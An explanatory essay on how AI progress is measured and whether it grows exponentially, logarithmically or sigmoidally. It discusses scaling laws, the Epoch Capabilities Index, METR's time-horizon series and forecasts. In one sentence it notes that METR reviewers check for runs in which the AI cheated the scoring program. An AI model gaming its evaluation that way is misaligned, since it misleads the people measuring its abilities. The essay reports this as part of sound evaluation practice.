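# Is AI progress exponential, logarithmic or sigmoidal? The evidence, and the comparison with fusion and quantum computing

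## The curves, and what "progress" is measured in

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a past trend, so they depend on which curve the forecaster thinks the trend follows. There are four competing views. The first is that AI capability grows exponentially or faster, by a constant or rising percentage each year. The second is that capability grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each equal gain requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. The third is that the recent fast growth is the steep part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that will soon level off. People who hold the fourth view compare AI with nuclear fusion and quantum computing, which have been promised for decades, and expect progress to be slower than linear, with each year adding less than the year before.

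Some of these views can be true together, because people who disagree about the curve have often chosen different units. A claim about growth needs a unit for progress and one for what it is plotted against, usually time, money or computing power.

### The curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in each unit of time, so y = a + bt. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in each unit of time, so y = a·2^(t/D), where the doubling time D is constant. Exponential growth can be slow, as with savings that earn 1% compound interest.

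Logarithmic growth, y = a + b·log₂(x), adds the same amount b each time x doubles. If x is time, each gain of b takes twice as long as the one before. Progress keeps slowing but has no ceiling.

A logistic curve, the standard form of the sigmoid, has a ceiling. Its formula is y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve stops getting steeper. At t₀, y is half of K.

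Growth can be faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes two kinds of such growth. Double-exponential growth, in which the number of doublings rises exponentially, gets very steep but has a finite value at every date. Hyperbolic growth, y = b / (t* − t), goes to infinity at the date t*. Ord illustrates it with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which machines do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, since the model is only supposed to hold for a while and then fail.

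The table starts every curve at 1; its bottom row is Solomonoff's case.

| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂(1 + t) | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 100 / (1 + 99·2^(−t)) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 14 | 56 | 91 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
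| Double exponential | 2^(2^(t/2) − 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 8 | 1,270 | 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 4 / (4 − t) | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |

Most of these curves follow from an equation Ord takes from growth economics, in which the rate of change of y equals k·y^r. The exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. Growth is slower than linear when r is negative, linear when r = 0 (no feedback), faster than linear but slower than exponential when r is between 0 and 1, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1. The logistic curve uses r = 1 and subtracts a braking term, k·y²/K, where K is the ceiling. This term has little effect while y is a small fraction of K, so the logistic and exponential rows of the table nearly agree up to year 3. Logistic growth is fastest when y reaches half the ceiling, in this case after about 6.6 years,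 and approaches zero as y approaches K.

### Progress per year and progress per unit of resources

The most important resource in these debates is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts it in floating point operations (FLOP). Training compute increases with the amount of training data and the complexity of the model, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) explains.

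The same progress can be logarithmic in compute and linear in time if compute grows exponentially. Suppose capability equals the base-2 logarithm of compute, measured relative to its starting level, and compute doubles every six months. After one year, compute is 4 times its starting level and capability has risen from 0 to 2. After five years, compute is 1,024 times its starting level and capability is 10. In symbols, capability after t years = log₂(2^(2t)) = 2t, a straight line rising by two units a year.

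If compute doubles only every two years, capability still rises in a straight line, but by half a unit a year. If compute stops growing, so does capability. A chart against time would then show a plateau, and a reader might conclude that the technology had reached its limit, even though another doubling of compute would raise capability by as much as before.

The same growth in compute can produce different capability curves, depending on how capability relates to compute. In this example, capability would quadruple every year if it were proportional to compute, and double if it were proportional to its square root. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that exponential growth in compute may produce linear or exponential growth in capability, "or anything in-between".

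The compute in that statement is "effective" compute. Developers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, and Genewein and colleagues count these savings as if they were extra hardware. They multiply the growth in computing power per dollar, dollars spent, and algorithmic efficiency. If all three grow exponentially and one settles at a slower rate, the product still grows exponentially but takes longer to double. The factors may not be independent, though. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models researchers as needing compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so in its model a compute slowdown hurts capability both directly and by slowing research.

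### Benchmarks, the time horizon and the ECI

Compute is an input, and researchers mostly measure the output with benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes a typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the fraction completed. It can rank models loosely, but the size of a gain means little because it depends on which tasks the designer included. If 60 of 300 problems can be solved with the same skill, a model that acquires it gains 20 percentage points. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, with scores crowding near the top.

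The time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives that curve as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and β is the steepness. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

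A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for capable people new to the job, and METR thinks experts already familiar with the work would probably be faster. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

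The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the statistics examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula: expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on a benchmark with slope 0.08 and about 13 on one with slope 0.21. Epoch AI fixed the scale by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

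### The same models on three curves

Suppose six hypothetical models are released a year apart, each scoring 10 ECI points higher than the last. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so each model's time horizon would be about four times the previous one's. The models are all tested on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2.

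| Year | ECI | Time horizon in minutes | log₂ of the time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 130 | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 140 | 16 | 4 | 27% |
| 3 | 150 | 64 | 6 | 73% |
| 4 | 160 | 256 | 8 | 95% |
| 5 | 170 | 1,024 | 10 | 99% |

The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon both rise in a straight line, while the time horizon itself rises exponentially and the benchmark score follows a sigmoid with its inflection point halfway between years 2 and 3. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), likewise argues that the ECI's shallow line and the time horizon's upward curve in the published charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

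The last column can mislead whether people use it to argue that progress is exponential or that it is slowing. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises an exponential curve fitted to scores on GDPval, a benchmark in which models compete with human experts at professional tasks. The curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it implied that by late April the models would beat the experts more than 100% of the time. That objection is right, but the essay also takes the S-shape of several such charts at face value, as evidence that AI improvement is slowing. This does not follow, because a percentage has to flatten near 100% however fast the models improve. In the table, the score gains 46 points in one year and 4 points two years later, while the models improve by 10 ECI points every year and their time horizon quadruples.

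The names of trends can mislead in the same way as axes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves, from linear to hyperbolic, to several measures of capability, and takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting them. A "linear" trend in the time horizon is therefore exponential in hours, and an "exponential" trend is doubly exponential.

### Whether any unit is the right one

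Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential may depend more on the measure than on the machines. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points per decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the true one.

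According to Lewis, saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere. Saying that it grows by a constant percentage also requires a true zero, which kelvin has and Celsius lacks. The time horizon has a true zero, but the ECI doesn't. A rise from 130 to 150 on the ECI looks like 15% growth, but if Epoch AI had placed the zero 120 points higher, the same rise would run from 10 to 30 and look like a tripling. A percentage growth rate for the ECI is therefore meaningless, though a straight line stays straight wherever the zero is placed.

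Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory. Lewis objects that the spacing comes from the assumed logistic formula, and that a clipped straight line fits the benchmark data about as well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868 for the two versions).

Hours seem a more reliable unit, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts the time horizon among the few natural units. Lewis is not convinced. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. Lewis also suspects that the exponential trend partly reflects how people work, since the time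 a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours may still be a sensible unit for economic usefulness, as Lewis partly grants. The best unit probably depends on the question. Hours suit someone who wants to know how long a job can be before an AI fails at it, though no unit clearly measures intelligence itself.

The distinction between bounded and unbounded measures survives many changes of unit. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that a curve that goes to infinity at some date does so on both scales. According to Ge and colleagues, METR introduced the time horizon because accuracy stops at 100% and so cannot show whether growth is exponential. Yet an unbounded measure can still describe a bounded skill. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which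 goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. The time horizon behaves in much the same way. An infinite one would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of task that METR tests, and such a system might still be worse than a person at learning on the job.

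## The view that AI capability grows exponentially or faster

The best evidence for exponential growth is METR's series of time horizons. It starts in February 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is more than 14 doublings in seven years, and the estimates lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The series shows growth over time, so it is compatible with logarithmic returns to compute.

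### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. A typical task is to write a specified function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. The people METR hires average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR usually collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

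The AI attempts each task about six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program, and re-score them where necessary. METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI's results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

Success rates fall quite gradually as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that an AI's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. An AI with a one-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. According to METR, the 80% horizons follow a very similar trend to the 50% horizons, so requiring more reliability lowers the trend line without much changing its slope.

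The last step is a linear regression of the horizon's base-2 logarithm on the AI's release date. If the line rises by two units a year, the horizon doubles every six months. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so the exponential growth comes entirely from the data, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. They do not dispute that growth in their re-analysis.

METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a logistic curve over time because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but a weak reason to think no ceiling exists.

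### The trend since 2019

The original paper used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. Doubling times were similar, and no domain's horizon clearly grew more slowly than exponentially. But the horizons themselves differed enormously between domains, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Exponential growth therefore looks fairly general, but a figure such as 12 hours applies only to tasks like METR's.

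In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals, and the last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
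|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 170 tasks | 196 (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 170 tasks | 165 (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 228 tasks | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 170 tasks | 109 | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | 228 tasks | 89 | 17 times |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, whichever suite METR uses. This is the main argument from the series for faster-than-exponential growth. Epoch AI also finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. However, a single switch from a slow exponential to a steeper one around 2024 would produce much the same table. The doubling time will keep shrinking only if something keeps shortening it, and the usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this is already happening.

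Part of the change in the table comes from the new task suite rather than the models. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line since 2023 steeper and increased the estimated pace of progress by about 20%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

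The next table shows how the uncertainty has grown. All the rows except the last are METR's January estimates.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in minutes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |
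| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | 318–3,960 |

GPT-5's other figure, 2 hours 17 minutes, comes from the older suite. The 293-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is more recent than the one in the table, and METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published predictions on 14 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the faster recent pace might continue, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

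Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within weeks. By early March, Cotra (2026) had called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The horizon had grown from five hours to about 12 hours in two and a half months, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra's new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure is weak evidence by itself. Its 95% range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have been barely higher than that of Opus 4.5, or already well above Cotra's 80th percentile for December. The range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the pace METR estimated in January.

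Cotra relied more on a simple count. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. These jobs had unusually precise specifications, so they probably overstate what the agents could do with an ordinary assignment. Still, it had become hard to believe that in ten months agents would fail half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours.

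Many people already thought the seven-month trend was aggressive, but a forecaster who took it seriously and allowed for some acceleration still predicted too little progress.

### How accurate the horizons are

The wide range for Opus 4.6 follows from the method. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% near the end of the data or beyond it, and a few more failures can move that point by many hours. Adding long tasks narrows the range. When METR did this in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

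But even the larger suite soon had too few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours. It describes the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical model. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last point on the old chart, along with the warning about horizons above 16 hours.

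Many of the human times are also estimates, especially for the longest tasks, which matter most. The January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

These errors distort the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were too low by half, every horizon would double, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing slope. Only an error that changes with task length affects the doubling time. The horizon doubled about 7.7 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.5 months. If the guessed times for long tasks were so inflated that Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of six hours, the doubling time would be 5.2 months, which is still shorter than in the original paper.

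A more thorough check gives a similar answer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, re-ran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

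ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easier tasks. Recent horizons would then be too low, and the real trend would be steeper than the published one.

Nguyen and Fithian ask whether equal steps in the horizon are equally hard. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. They replaced this line with a flexible curve that can never fall and has the same shape for every AI, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They also built a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty and similar tasks share part of it. Both versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 scoring measures, though the advantage for most individual AIs was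 too small to be certain.

The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An AI that can do METR's three-minute tasks is therefore not far from doing its 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although it is also a tenfold increase and covers the same distance on METR's chart. Two AIs with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have similar chances of success at every task length.

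This undermines some dramatic readings of the chart, particularly for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons mostly fell in the flat stretch. Some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% ranges. The old and new fits nearly agree for the strongest models.

It affects the overall trend surprisingly little. The fuller model also gives each AI an ability score, based on its results at all task lengths. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the re-estimated horizons did. METR's line may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks task length in hours.

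This result only partly supports the exponential view. The steady rise still appears under a better statistical model. But if the line mainly shows ability, the rise is linear on an abstract scale, and calling it exponential depends on converting ability into hours. The ability scale also has a weakness, which Lewis raises as an objection to the ECI, because its spacing comes from an assumed logistic formula.

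### METR's longer tasks

METR replaced the exhausted suite on 20 November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It also says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

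Judging by the longer tasks, exponential growth probably continued past 16 hours, the most that anyone could measure in May, up to about 40 hours, at least for work that a program can check. Predictions of a plateau on such tasks in 2026 were wrong.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is weaker evidence that growth is still speeding up. It falls within METR's January range of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, and it is longer than the January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The change of tasks could also account for some of the difference, as it did in January. The new figure fits an exponential with a constant doubling time since about 2024 as well as it fits a gradual acceleration.

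A working week is about 40 hours, so the frontier in late November was near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the revised guess of more than 100 hours. The comparison is rough because Cotra had the old kind of task in mind, but it suggests that the trend was a better guide than the first impression of a single strong model in February.

Adding longer tasks does not show that the difficulty gap between day-long and week-long tasks is as large as the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian warned a month before the update that the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time need not continue beyond the range of the old suite. If difficulty levels off again, a chart of horizons will shoot up even if the models improve only a little. If difficulty rises more steeply, the chart will flatten even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

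Difficulty may level off as tasks get longer. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to split up than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging a failing test, but they can work on different parts of a month-long software project at the same time, and a project of several years can nearly always be split this way. METR excludes trivial cases, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An ordinary software project is harder to exclude, because splitting it well is part of the work.

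In the extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Its time horizon would become practically infinite without a large increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project rely on a shared understanding that isn't in the written plan, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder merely because it has more pieces.

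All of this concerns tasks with a checkable result. Models did noticeably worse on the judgement tasks in METR's update. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that time horizons in the companies' own day-to-day work are far shorter.

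## The view that AI capability grows with the logarithm of resources

METR plots ability against time, so its chart doesn't show how much each doubling cost. People who hold the logarithmic view attribute the steady progress of recent years to exponential growth in spending on computing power, and they expect progress to slow, though not necessarily stop, when that growth slows.

Ord makes the argument at length in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times as much training compute. In most areas of life, needing 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would suggest that an approach was failing. Computer scientists associate exponential growth in resources for linear gains with brute force, such as trying every possible solution in turn.

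### How a scaling law gives a factor of a million

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The usual scaling law, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute and A is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

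Halving the part of the loss above L∞ requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α). OpenAI's original 2020 scaling paper found an exponent of 0.05 and assumed no irreducible loss, so halving the whole loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years.

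A power law differs slightly from a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Starting from a loss of 6, the first such increase would cut the loss by 0.65 points and the sixth by 0.37, leaving a loss of 3.0. The number of times the loss halves grows exactly with the logarithm of compute, but the total reduction in points grows slightly more slowly.

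### Newer exponents

The factor of a million is still widely quoted, but it depends on leaving out the irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects exponents from papers published since 2020. Nearly all the fits without an irreducible term, including recent ones, give about 0.05. Fits with the term describe only the reducible loss, and their exponents are usually larger. The best known of these is 0.154, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. Omitting the term can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes part of the gap between the OpenAI and DeepMind results to the choice of formula, along with the scale of the experiments and how each team counted compute.

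The last column of the table assumes that compute grows fivefold each year.

| Fit | Exponent | Loss it describes | Compute needed to halve it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.050 | Total | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.154 | Reducible | 90 times | 2.8 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.120 | Reducible | 320 times | 3.6 |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, one power law | 0.074 | Reducible | 12,000 times | 5.8 |
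| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, two power laws | 0.030 | Reducible, at large scale | 11 billion times | 14 |

The bottom two rows are fits to the same training runs. A single power law gives an irreducible loss of about 1.0. Adding a second power law, which lets the loss fall quickly at first and slowly later, fits better and gives an irreducible loss of about 0.1, but it predicts far worse returns at large scale. These runs used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so neither exponent is a reliable guide to the largest models.

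Ord's "million times" therefore describes total loss fairly but reducible loss poorly. If Chinchilla's irreducible loss of 1.69 is right, a model with a loss of 2 could never halve its total loss, but it could halve the reducible part with 90 times the compute. Even that estimate supports the logarithmic view, because the next halving would take another 90-fold increase in compute.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

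Developers of reasoning models also spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Inference compute is what a model uses each time it works on a problem after training, and a reasoning model uses more of it by writing a longer chain of thought.

OpenAI published charts showing how the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, rose with inference compute and with reinforcement learning (RL) compute. Ord compares their slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Data for o1's successor, o3, showed roughly the same pattern.

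GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute (the compute for the initial training on text) than GPT-3. Ord then estimates that matching a step like this would take about 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more RL compute. The estimate combines rough ratios, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so the million-fold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

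RL looked like an efficient use of compute at first because developers had used so little of it. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading developers were close to using equal amounts.

Each step of improvement costs less through inference than through training, but the developer pays for inference again on every problem. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord describes a puzzle that a ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes. The preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve it.

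A straight line on these charts can't continue past 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead fits a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate, R₀ its starting value, A its ceiling, B the steepness and C_mid the compute at the midpoint. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only at far more compute than is available to most RL training. Before the plateau, a straight line in log C also fits very well. Both laws predicted results reliably at up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning.

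The choice between a sigmoid and a straight line matters near the top of a benchmark. If scores can run from 0 to 100%, the sigmoid implies that going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/B) times the compute, so Ord's factor of 10,000 for RL corresponds to a B of about 0.3. Going from 80% to 95% would then take about 180 times as much compute, compared with 10 times for a straight line.

### Why progress would slow down without stopping

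Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5, so total compute has grown by a factor of about 3.75 a year. If investment levelled off while hardware kept improving at the same rate, the logarithm of compute would rise at log 1.5 / log 3.75, or 31%, of its former pace. An improvement that used to take two and a half years would take about eight.

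That calculation leaves out better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the logarithm of effective compute would rise at 62% of its former pace. Neither calculation produces a plateau, but many people would mistake the slower pace for one, because improvements in small, frequent releases are already hard to notice.

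Ord forecasts a milder slowdown than the phrase "a million times" might suggest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion from February, Ord guessed that the boost AI progress gets from scaling compute would roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. The rapid growth of the time horizon during 2026 doesn't contradict this guess, but it fits less well with Ord's suggestion in October 2025 that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

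Ord also accepts that a new way of using compute could take over whenever an old one stops producing gains. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test. If progress doesn't slow in 2027, Ord could be wrong about the returns to scaling, or someone could have found a new method.

### Whether small falls in error bring large gains in ability

Loss is an average over single tokens and doesn't directly measure how useful an AI system is. Small changes in that average add up over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.01 (in natural-logarithm units), the probability that the model assigns to a typical 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A model's ability to complete long tasks without a mistake can therefore rise quickly even while its loss falls slowly.

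METR's series suggests that something like this happened. The time horizon grew about 21,600-fold in the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it multiplied about 78,000 times in that time, and the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.9, compared with 0.05 for the reciprocal of the loss. Using effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues think grows about tenfold a year, the power is about 0.6. These figures only compare two trends, and they don't isolate the effect of training compute, because RL and longer reasoning also contributed. But they are so far from 0.05 that we can't infer much from the loss exponent about how quickly useful ability grows.

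This greatly weakens the logarithmic view as an objection to METR's chart, because returns can be logarithmic when measured in ECI points and still follow a power law when measured in hours.

Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than loss, but is more sceptical of OpenAI's stronger claim that compute drives its revenue. OpenAI published two graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year. For the claim to hold, revenue would have to stay almost exactly proportional to compute despite changes in training methods, customers and competition. As Tremlett and Ord discuss, it is at least as likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

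Some problems may also be solvable only above a threshold of spending. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that no $100 query could. Genewein and colleagues give examples from 2026 of work that models could do only at high cost, including the proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Logarithmic returns would not deter a customer who needs such a result, since a cheaper run that gets most of the way to a proof is worth little.

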